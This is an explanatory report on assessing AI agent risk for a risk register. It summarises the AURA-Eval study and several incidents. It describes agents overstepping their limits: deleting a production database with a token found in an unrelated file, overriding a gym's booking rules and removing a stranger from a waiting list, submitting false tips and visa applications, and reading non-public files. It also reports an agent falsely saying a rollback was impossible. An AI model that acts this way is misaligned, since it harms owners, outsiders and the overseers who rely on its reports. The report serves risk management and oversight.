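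Doshi and colleagues' strictest remedy blocks all email once the agent has listed the calendar events. This prevents the leak, but the agent has to list events to find a clash, so the rule would also block the notice to coworkers, which the researchers require. They also suggest looser options, such as hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, or allowing only messages that follow an approved template. For most offices, a template that contains only the meeting's title and its old and new times would be the better choice.

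STPA takes more effort than the five steps. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes safety engineering methods of this kind as rigorous but labour-intensive. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), people have only recently begun to apply STPA to the most advanced AI systems. STPA is most worthwhile for an agent that has both access to private data and a way to contact outsiders.

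### The pre-mortem

A pre-mortem is quicker and needs no diagrams. Before launch, the people involved imagine that several months have passed and the agent has caused a disaster. Each person independently writes down how it happened, and the group then compares the stories. Because everyone assumes the project failed, people can voice doubts without seeming disloyal.

This brings out knowledge that isn't in any list of permissions. The shop's bookkeeper might remember that suppliers announce new bank details by email. If a fraudster sends a forged announcement and the assistant confirms it and forwards it from the owner's address, the bookkeeper may pay the wrong account. The assistant has no access to the bank, so a team that looked only at its logins would miss this risk.

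The results depend on who takes part. Engineers alone would probably not have thought of the suppliers. The UK government has experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies review its risks, partly to avoid groupthink. The Covid-19 Inquiry wants critics from outside government to challenge the government's plans. A small company could invite its bookkeeper, someone from customer service and one person who had no part in building the agent.

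### Whether an agent's caution counts as a safeguard

All these methods assume that the agent might make the damaging call. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably 20 language models notice the danger and stop.

They vary the risk of an action along six dimensions:

| Dimension | Milder case | Worse case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm intensity | A message contains a scheduling error | It contains leaked credentials |
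| Scale | One recipient | All employees |
| Target susceptibility | An adult who knows technology well | A child |
| System dependency | A personal draft | An email template that the whole company uses |
| Oversight | Someone must confirm the action | The action runs without review |
| Reversibility | A deleted file that users can recover | Confidential information made public |

A team can also use these dimensions as a checklist for the worst-case column. Mistakenly emailing one colleague may be trivial, but the team can check each row of the table to see whether the agent's permissions allow the worse version.

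The tests begin with 157 records of agents at work, all involving risks that arise without an attacker. Shang and colleagues cut each record off just as the risk appears or just before the harmful step, and ask a model what it would think and do next. They then change one dimension of the situation and keep the rest as similar as they can. They also write some situations in two versions, one where the agent can do the job safely and one where it can't and should refuse, ask or suggest something else. These steps produce 1,249 test items. Three language models vote on whether each response is safe.

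The models were much better at taking a safe route when one existed than at declining to go ahead when none did. The five leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases when there was a safe way to do the job, and in 27% to 40% when there wasn't. For the ten general-purpose models in the weaker, open-weight group (models that anyone can download), those rates were 12% to 22% and 58% to 83%.

Removing oversight had an especially large effect. Shang and colleagues tested nine models in situations where the model had originally acted safely. After they removed the check on the action, 45 of 86 responses became unsafe (52%). The four leading models did better, but 16 of their 44 responses still became unsafe (36%). Increasing the scale instead made 14 of 78 responses unsafe across all nine models (18%).

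In one of these situations, a user wants to send a marketing agency a file of customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers. When the user asked the model to check for sensitive data first, eight of the nine models acted safely, mostly by asking the user to confirm. When the user instead approved sharing "standard marketing contact info" in advance and became unavailable, all nine sent the file. This result is less damning because the user had given permission as well as removing the check, and a human assistant might have sent the file too. But the contents were just as sensitive as before, and most of the models stopped describing them that way.

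The percentages can't be used directly as likelihoods in a register, because Shang and colleagues deliberately chose dangerous situations and tested only the next step. An agent might later correct its mistake or make it worse. The judging is also imperfect. A five-model panel agreed with people on 79% of 84 sample actions, and the three-model panel performed about as well overall. The leading models in the test, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, date from early 2026, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the results are strong enough to conclude that a model's caution can't replace a limit on its permissions. The shop's clean-up runs at night, when nobody is there to check, so its worst case should assume that the agent won't stop itself.

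### Failures that nobody has imagined

A team can only write down failures it can think of, and agents may fail in ways nobody has seen before. Incident libraries such as the AI Incident Database help by collecting failures from many organisations. *The AI Risk Register* recommends reviewing an entry whenever an incident elsewhere suggests a new threat or the agent gets a new tool or model. But a library contains only what people noticed and reported, so the first organisation to suffer a new kind of failure gets no warning from it.

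Simulated trials can reveal behaviour that nobody predicted. The shop could run its assistant for a week on a copy of the mailbox filled with invented customers, then look for unexpected calls. Such a trial can reveal only what the copy makes possible, so if the copy lacks the bookkeeper's old message, the assistant can't send the spreadsheet. Rare mistakes are also easy to miss, because one that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 runs.

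Doshi and colleagues search more thoroughly by using software to check every possible sequence of steps, up to a fixed length, in a mathematical model of their calendar agent. The software quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the agent had no rules, but found none once the rules were in place. The agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify the guests under those rules. The guarantee applies only to the tools in the model, and only if someone has labelled the private data correctly.

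A team could also ask a language model to suggest failures, but the suggestions need checking too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to tools of this kind and finds hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis, or a report released with unresolved errors.

Setting limits that hold whatever the cause takes less imagination. The UK government can't predict exactly how emergencies will unfold, so it prepares for consequences that many of them share, such as disruption to essential services. Similarly, the shop could set its mail system to limit the assistant to 20 recipients an hour. At most 60 people would then receive the spreadsheet in three hours, whether the cause was a misunderstanding, an attacker or a software fault. The limit has to count recipients, because one message can go to thousands, and the agent must not be able to change it. It still wouldn't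 prevent harm within the limit, such as sending the whole spreadsheet to one competitor.

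## What reported incidents show about damage and recovery

The shop can cap the number of recipients the assistant can reach without knowing what will go wrong. Reports of accidents elsewhere can still improve the shop's register, especially the columns on backups and repair, because people who lose data often describe which copies survived and what they did next. The fullest account is of the accident at PocketOS, whose founder and hosting company each published a version.

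### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments, customers and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, an agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one those companies depend on. The founder, Jer Crane, described the loss a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, before he knew whether he would get the data back.

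The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in the staging environment, it ran into a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. This required a token, a kind of password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete live data. With a single call that took nine seconds, the agent deleted the production database and the backups stored on the same volume. Railway's system didn't require confirmation.

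The agent had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but the instructions didn't stop it. This supports IMDA's advice to enforce limits through the system rather than the prompt.

Teams usually list an agent's access by the credentials they have given it. Such a list would have left out this token, which nobody gave to the agent but which was in a file it could read. The shop should therefore search every machine its agent works on for stored passwords and tokens, and find out what each one allows. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known that it could delete volumes.

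#### Rebuilding from a three-month-old copy

The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. Crane's team restored it, and the rental companies could use the software again, but three months of reservations and new customer records were missing. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the companies had no record of who they were.

Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe, the payment company, kept billing the newest customers even though their accounts were missing from the restored database. Crane expected this mismatch to take weeks to fix. He also contacted lawyers.

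Crane gives no figures, but the list helps in estimating a repair cost. Restoring an old backup creates more work, because payment companies, calendars and customers' inboxes hold newer records that don't match the restored database. If the shop restored last week's orders, it would have to deal with customers who had paid since the backup.

#### Whether the data came back

By Sunday, Crane had posted that Railway had recovered PocketOS's data, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed this to ABC News (Leib, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, 2026). Many early reports had relied on Crane's first post, which attracted more than 6.8 million views. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026), for example, describes manual rebuilding at PocketOS because the company had no easy way to recover the data.

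It is less certain that every record was recovered. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was "back up with all their data". Crane has said publicly that Railway restored the data, but not whether it restored all of it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". There is no obvious reason to doubt Railway, but only Crane could confirm that nothing is missing.

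PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days, from the deletion on Friday afternoon to the recovery on Sunday. Crane and Cooper both say the recovery took 30 minutes, but they count from when they got in touch with each other. Crane had publicly alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. An organisation that sets an RTO should use the two days as its guide, because the whole delay affects its customers.

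Even restoring all the data couldn't undo the disruption to the rental companies that Saturday, so the deletion wasn't a restorable action. PocketOS could only compensate the companies, for example with refunds.

#### What the two companies dispute

Crane complains that every Railway token has full powers and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed. A customer could limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project, but PocketOS's token covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job needed.

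The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Abdelwahab describes narrower tokens that work only in certain places, and Crane also wanted to limit what a token could do there. Abdelwahab mentions detailed permissions only for outside apps that log in on a user's behalf. He doesn't say that a token limited to one project would have been unable to delete a volume in that project, so customers who choose a narrower token should still test what it can delete.

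They also disagree about backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the agent's call had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. He doesn't make clear which copy Railway used. Either way, Crane could neither see nor restore the copy himself, so his recovery depended on reaching the right person at Railway. The shop shouldn't count such a copy in its register unless its host has promised access within a set time.

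#### What Railway changed

Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo deleting a volume, but the older route that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to that route and also delayed the deletion of backups. It promised to make clearer what each token can access.

The 48-hour delay would have solved PocketOS's problem, because Crane noticed the loss within minutes, but it helps less when nobody is watching. If the shop's agent deleted a volume on a Friday evening before a long weekend, the delay would run out on Sunday evening, before staff returned on Tuesday.

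Railway's other measures are more limited than they sound. Its Guardrails feature, which Cooper promoted after the incident, lets administrators block certain actions by other users. When Abdelwahab wrote, it covered only two network settings, so it could not block deletions. He also recommends connecting agents through a Railway service with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That claim is too strong, because a fixed set of tools rules out some calls but doesn't stop an agent from using a permitted tool on the wrong project.

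### Copies that were too close to the original

In July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells the case in Russian from a Reddit post. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command starts by emptying a scratch database, but the agent gave it the live database, so it emptied that instead.

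The command reset all 22 tables. The site lost its users, reviews and ratings, along with almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the command rebuilt the database from outdated files that didn't include them. Backups and other sources still held most of the information, but the developer had to rebuild the site and refill the database.

An approval gate might not have prevented this. A person who saw a request to compare two structures could easily have approved it, and a rule that stops only commands with "delete" in their name would have let it through. Removing the login's right to empty tables would have been more reliable, because the database would have blocked the operation regardless of the command's name.

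In September another developer reported on Reddit that he had lost files after asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analyses stock-options data. He had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, ten of the eleven jobs went smoothly. In the last one, the agent cleared out an old test folder containing 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another place on the computer. These junctions pointed to the live files, and the agent deleted 48,218 of them in 103 seconds.

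The cleanup also destroyed the project's local history in Git, a program that stores earlier versions of files. Git could still list thousands of file names but could no longer recover their contents. The developer admitted that he hadn't been using GitHub properly, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The cleanup could not have reached an up-to-date copy there. Reddit users suggested file-recovery software, but there is no report of whether it worked, and the original post has since disappeared.

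Claude Code's undo feature wouldn't have restored the deleted files. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* reports that, according to the official documentation, the feature covers changes made with the agent's own editing tools but not files that the agent deletes, moves or copies through system commands. A register entry that lists an undo feature is therefore incomplete until someone has checked which actions the feature covers.

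The developer's instruction to use copies was sensible, but his copy contained links back to the originals. The shop could make a similar mistake when it tests its clean-up agent on a copy of the order database. If the copy is still connected to the shop's mail system, deleting a copied order could send a cancellation notice to a real customer.

### An agent's claim that nothing can be recovered

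The Information reported that in the summer of 2025 a service from Replit, a coding company, deleted the contents of a customer's database without permission. The customer, software investor Jason Lemkin, wrote on X that the service's agent had told him a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked.

If the shop's agent deleted 2,000 orders and then falsely reported that no copy existed, staff might begin $40,000 of unnecessary re-entry work. They should first look for copies themselves and ask the hosting company, as Crane did. They should also stop the agent and save the system's current state, in case an attempted repair makes things worse.

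Some suppliers now sell help with this problem. The Information reports that Rubrik, which makes software for recovering data after cyberattacks, was testing a tool to undo the actions of malfunctioning agents.

### When a company blames people instead of AI

In October 2026 the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* because the finished edit had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the season.

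TV4's explanation changed. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the channel first said it knew nothing about an agent, then its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, denied that an agent had acted on its own, and finally TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, not AI. News outlets also reported Lindqvist's remarks differently. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* quotes her as calling the claim about an agent untrue, while Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* says she did not rule out AI.

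Human error and an agent's deletion could both be part of the same accident, for instance if an employee gave an agent too much access. But TV4 denies that AI was involved and has kept the details of its investigation private, and Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that there are no reports of what the agent was meant to do on the server. A company shouldn't count this case as evidence of how agents behave.

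The TV4 incident is better evidence about recovery, because TV4 itself says that Mastiff's backup failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors can make the season again, but the premiere has moved from 22 November to some time in 2027. Aftonbladet put the loss at several hundred days of work, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. If that means 300 eight-hour days, at the $80 an hour that the shop pays, the labour would cost $192,000, and the late premiere would add to that.

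Amazon gave a similar explanation for an interruption to its cloud business in December 2025. The Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs in one region and could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

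Amazon didn't deny that an AI tool was involved, so the disagreement is mostly about blame. On both accounts, tighter permissions would have prevented the interruption, which is what matters for a risk register.

### Harm to people outside the organisation

In most of these cases, the owners lost their own data or data that customers had entrusted to them, but an Australian case in August 2026 affected a stranger. A user's AI assistant changed a gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026).

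The financial harm was presumably small, but the case shows the difficulty of working out the worst outcome from an agent's permissions. The user might have written that the assistant could book and cancel his own classes, because a gym intends its members to do only that, but the booking system accepted more. A team whose agent uses other companies' websites can't inspect those systems, so it should assume that some of them enforce their rules badly.

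Time also affects whether anyone can undo such an action. If the gym's staff notice immediately, they can restore the customer's place on the list. After the class, they can only apologise or offer a free session. The user's own backups don't help, because the record belongs to the gym.

The Australian Signals Directorate, which includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, used the case to repeat its advice on human approval, particularly for agents that deal with outside services or other users. It also advises companies that run websites to scan their software for weaknesses and check who is using their services. The gym might therefore need a register entry about agents even if it never deploys an agent itself.

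False information can also do harm outside the organisation. Anthropic published a report on cases where its model Claude took unintended actions in other organisations' systems. According to Observator News, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a US police website in July 2026 while carrying out test tasks. The Insider reports that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete and false visa applications through the US State Department's website.

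An organisation that withdraws a false tip can't give investigators back the time they spent on it, and the press accounts don't include what the police or the State Department spent. These incidents also suggest that tests can cause harm. A company that tests an agent on an invented customer still has to stop it from sending forms to real recipients.

Sometimes an agent does harm only by reading something. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files in a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Restoring a system cannot make such files secret again. GovTech Review reports that the Department of Home Affairs issued a mandatory direction to government entities after the incident, so the response extended beyond the organisation concerned.

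### The cases side by side

The table contains the cases with enough detail to compare. "Not reported" means that the published accounts don't give the information.

| Case | Access held | Outcome | State of backups | Time to recover | What stayed lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit customer, July 2025 | The customer's database | The agent deleted its contents | A rollback worked, although the agent had said it couldn't | Not reported | Not reported |
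| Amazon, December 2025 | More than intended, because of wrongly set access controls | A cost-tracking tool stopped working in one region. Amazon blames user error | Not reported | 13 hours | No data loss reported |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token for the whole hosting account, found in an unrelated file | The agent deleted the live database and its visible backups | PocketOS could find only a three-month-old copy, but Railway had a newer one | About two days | Possibly no data, but a day's normal business for the rental companies |
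| Personal website, July 2026 | The live database, with freedom to run commands | The agent reset 22 tables | They covered part of the data | Not reported | Some content, which the developer had to recreate |
| Options-data project, September 2026 | The developer's files, including live ones through links | The agent deleted 48,218 files | The agent destroyed the local history, and the developer had no proper copy elsewhere | Not reported | Possibly all 48,218 files |
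| *The Challenge*, October 2026 | Reportedly a production server | The finished edit disappeared. TV4 denies that AI was the cause | The backup failed, but the raw footage survived | Months, with the premiere moved to 2027 | Several hundred days of editing |
| Australian gym, August 2026 | A booking system that accepted forbidden changes | The agent removed a stranger from a waiting list | The user had no copy of the gym's records | Not reported | The stranger's place, unless the gym restored it |

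The amount of data an agent deletes is a poor predictor of how hard recovery will be. PocketOS lost all the data it could access but recovered it in about two days because someone else held a copy. The personal website was far less important, but its developer still had to recreate part of it. A register that records only how much data an agent could delete would miss this difference.

The incidents vary much less in speed. The deletions at PocketOS and in the options-data project each took less than two minutes, and Antipov says that the website's database was gone within ten minutes. Nobody stepped in before the damage was complete in any of these three cases. The shop should therefore assume that it will have to repair a deletion after it has finished.

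### What case reports can't show

These cases don't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many agents did similar work without trouble. Crane lists earlier complaints about Cursor, including a deletion that cost $57,000 and a user who lost a dissertation, and calls them a clear pattern. The complaints do show that PocketOS wasn't the only user to report damage. But a popular tool will collect more complaints than an obscure one even if the popular tool is safer, so the shop can't use the list to decide whether to avoid Cursor. Surveys and usage data are better sources for rates.

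News coverage also over-represents failed recoveries. If Railway had restored the database within half an hour of Crane's first message, he might never have written his post. Companies that quickly restore a deleted table have little reason to tell anyone, and some have good reasons not to. Published cases therefore probably make recovery look harder than it usually is. Disclosures could have the opposite bias, because an organisation may not know that an agent has leaked something.

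The accounts of the lost website and the lost options-data files each come from a single Reddit post, and no second party has confirmed either. Their technical details are plausible, but neither case should have as much weight in a register as PocketOS, where the customer and the host agree about the call, the token's excessive access and the recovery.

The agent's explanation is even weaker evidence, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the cause. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed instead of checking. Crane treats this as a confession, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* rightly advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. A team investigating an accident should rely on the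 log of tool calls, which records what the agent did, and treat the agent's explanation as a suggestion to check.

Reports can also be out of date or wrong. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, describes "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage but doesn't mention the recovery. The outage figure seems to come from Crane's first post, which he wrote 30 hours after the deletion. By then the rental companies were already using the old copy, and the recent data was still missing. The AI Incident Database records that Railway helped recover the data. Leib describes the recovery correctly but calls Cursor Railway's product, although the two companies are separate. Anyone who copies a case into a register should look for a later statement from the people involved.

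For row 14, the shop could note that an agent at PocketOS deleted a live database and its visible backups with a token that nobody had given it, and that the host confirmed both the deletion and the recovery. Because the same chain of events has happened elsewhere, the shop's worst plausible outcome is more credible. The incident is not a basis for changing the 10% in the shop's likelihood column.

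## What surveys and usage data show about risk and readiness

The shop can't estimate a rate for its likelihood column from published accidents, but usage data and surveys come closer to providing one. A company that supplies language models can count what its customers' agents do, although these counts cover actions rather than accidents. Researchers can also ask organisations what has happened to them, but most of these surveys are sponsored by companies that sell products to address the problems.

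### How often agents do something irreversible

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public API in late 2025 and early 2026. The API lets developers build the model Claude into their own software.

Privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading the calls themselves, so Claude rated each one, using the agent's instructions and the conversation so far as context. It scored risk from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm), and it scored the agent's independence on a similar scale. It also judged whether there were safeguards, whether a person was involved and whether the action was irreversible:

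- 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step.
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer.

Human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. A register entry for a long, complicated job therefore shouldn't rely on the 73% average.

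#### Errors in the ratings

When Anthropic checked some of Claude's ratings by hand, those that reported no human involvement were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates comments handles text from people who aren't supervising it, and that text can be mistaken for human involvement. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. It also acknowledges that some customers may review an agent's work later, which Claude's ratings would miss.

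Rating errors matter even more for a rare category. With almost a million calls, chance alone would shift the 0.8% by only about 0.02 percentage points. But if Claude wrongly marked one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible and made no other mistakes, the true share would be about 0.3%. If it instead missed half of the irreversible calls and raised no false alarms, the true share would be 1.6%. These error rates are invented, but they show how rating errors could make the estimate inaccurate even with a sample this large.

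Some of the facts that determine whether an action is reversible aren't in the tool call. For example, the deletion call at PocketOS didn't show whether the hosting company held another copy of the data. Definitions also differ. The shop treats a mistaken cancellation notice as compensable, while Anthropic might count it as irreversible. Claude also couldn't distinguish real work from tests, and several of the riskiest groups of calls seem to be security evaluations in which no real data was at stake.

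#### Why a small share can still matter

If a company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day and 0.5% are irreversible, they make 500 irreversible calls a day. Most would be intended, such as a correct reply to a customer. But if one in 1,000 were a mistake, the company would make an irreversible mistake every two days on average. The 0.8% therefore shouldn't go in a risk register's likelihood column as it stands, because it counts all irreversible actions, not only the harmful ones.

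The average also hides large differences between agents. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, and agents that make many calls carry more weight. If a coding agent edits files 1,000 times and a mail assistant makes ten calls, five of which send an email, about 0.5% of their combined calls are irreversible, but half of the mail assistant's are. The shop would learn more from reviewing a week of its own assistant's calls than from copying the average.

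### What people do when they supervise agents

Data from Claude Code give a closer view of supervision. By default, users must approve each action. Anthropic found that new users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop.)

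Anthropic reads this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That strategy is reasonable for code, which people can test before anyone uses it, but it offers little protection against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

Approval may not involve much scrutiny. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, Anthropic's data show that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests may have been sensible, but an organisation shouldn't lower a risk's likelihood score just because someone has to click "approve".

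Managers describe more caution than the Claude Code data suggest. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, reported by Fortune (2025), 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or less important work. They were describing company policy, which may differ from what experienced programmers do in practice.

### How many organisations report incidents

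Mindgard's *5 Agentic AI Strategies for Risk Management* states that 53% of organisations have seen an agent exceed its intended permissions, and that 47% had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, took these figures from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry group. According to the Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 445 IT and security professionals answered online in September and November 2025. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

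The 53% figure from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) covers only respondents who said that agents exceed their permissions "occasionally or sometimes". Another 8% said never. The remaining 39% may have chosen a higher frequency or said they didn't know, so the share that has ever seen a violation could be anywhere from 53% to 92%. Zenity's chief executive nevertheless called violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which overstates the frequency that the 53% reported and may count people who weren't sure.

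Many violations may also be trivial. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) defines a scope violation as an agent exceeding its intended task, authority or access. Its first example is a purchasing agent that should only suggest suppliers but emails one for a quote. The 53% could include both that email and a deleted database, so it doesn't show how severe the violations were.

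Other surveys found higher incident rates. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a second survey, paid for and co-written by Token Security, another seller of agent security. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) describes a study supported by Rubrik, the data-recovery company. Mindgard also cites a figure from a survey by Gravitee.

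| Company behind the survey | Who answered | When | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | September and November 2025 | A security incident involving an AI agent in the past year | 47% |
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
| Gravitee | More than 900 respondents | Published February 2026 | Security incidents with AI agents | 88% |
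| Rubrik | 804 senior managers at companies with at least $500 million in revenue, all running agents | December 2025 to January 2026 | A disruptive agent-related incident, with no stated period | 98% |

Agents can't have become twice as dangerous in a few months, so most of the spread must come from the wording and the choice of respondents. The first two surveys are the easiest to compare because the same organisation ran both. If their samples were random, each figure would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, much too small to explain the 18-point gap. Part of the gap may be due to wording, since "agent-related incident" is a looser phrase than "security incident". The 98% figure comes only from large companies that already run agents, which had more opportunities for something to go wrong.

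The reported consequences are also suspicious. In the Token Security survey, 61% reported data exposure, 43% operational disruption and 35% financial losses as a result of incidents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, nobody reported an incident without a material effect on the business. Across hundreds of organisations, some incidents were probably harmless. Respondents probably left those out, or the answer options influenced their responses.

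Self-reporting can bias incident rates in either direction. People who have had an incident may be more willing to answer a survey about incidents, which would raise the rates. But according to the Cloud Security Alliance, 44% of respondents to the Zenity survey had little or no confidence that they could detect threats specific to agents. Some of those who reported no incident may therefore have missed one.

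In the Zenity survey, 58% of organisations said they need five hours or longer to detect and respond to an incident. This response time is useful for estimating a blast radius. Deleting one order a second, the shop's agent would clear all 2,000 open orders in about 33 minutes, long before most of the surveyed organisations would have responded.

### Whether organisations know which agents they run

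An organisation can't assess an agent it doesn't know about. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents and 32% kept one that was not real-time. Another 32% planned to build one within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. Strata, which sells identity software, commissioned the survey, and the Alliance's article doesn't give the number of respondents.

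So about half had some kind of list, but those lists may be incomplete. In the Token Security survey, 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered an unknown agent in the past year. The second figure is partly good news, because organisations have to look for unknown agents to discover them. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Without one, an unused agent may keep its login.

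An inventory can also leave out the risks that a register should record. It might list the shop's clean-up agent, its owner and the systems it can reach, without mentioning that the agent could delete the backups. Deloitte asked a broader question and found that roughly 80% of organisations lacked mature governance for agents. Its idea of maturity includes clear rules about which decisions need approval, real-time monitoring and records of what agents did. Those would help to fill in a register, but an organisation could have all of them without ever having estimated a repair cost.

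### Whether they can stop an agent or undo its work

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. In it, 29% said they were very confident that they could rapidly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, 35% said they were moderately confident, and 7% said they had no clear way to do it. Aembit, which sells access controls for agents, paid for the survey and helped write it.

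Baron also found that 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. This is opinion rather than an audit of permissions, but it supports basing worst cases on what an agent's login allows. The report's summary gives 68% as the share that "cannot clearly distinguish" an agent's actions from a person's, but that is everyone who didn't answer "very clearly", and some of them may be able to tell the two apart well enough.

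In the study by Economist Enterprise, only 30% of respondents had "robust, fully tested rollback capabilities" for reversing what an agent has done, and 43% said their recovery processes didn't cover all agents or types of incident. Almost all (95%) had targets for recovery time, but nearly half of those targets were informal or loosely defined. An informal target is little use as an RTO because nobody can tell whether a restore test has met it.

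Rubrik Zero Labs' *The State of the Agent* (2026) reports much worse results. Of 1,625 IT and security leaders, 88% wanted an "undo" button that could reverse an agent's specific actions without resetting the whole system, and none reported having one. The last figure is hard to believe if taken literally. If just 1% of such organisations had one, the chance of finding none in a random sample of that size would be less than one in ten million. Claude Code's undo feature and Git can already reverse some changes. Respondents probably imagined a button that works across every system, or had no good way to report something similar in the questionnaire. The report's own summary says only that "nearly all" leaders lack the ability.

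Rubrik sells a product for undoing agents' mistakes, so it benefits from both results. The 30% is still the better starting figure because the wording requires a tested capability and some respondents said they had one.

Fewer surveys ask whether organisations rehearse recovery. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports on a survey from Keepit, a backup company, of more than 300 IT decision-makers in Australia, New Zealand, Europe, the UK and the US. Of these, 94% were confident that their disaster recovery plans covered AI agents, but only 32% tested those plans monthly. Monthly testing is a demanding standard, so the 32% figure is weak evidence of neglect. Keepit's *The illusion of control* adds that only 1% rarely or never tested their recovery plans. A more serious problem is that tests of a general recovery plan may not include reversing an agent's changes. Staff might rehearse the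 loss of a whole data centre every month and never practise finding the 60 orders that an agent deleted among thousands it handled correctly.

### Using these figures in a register

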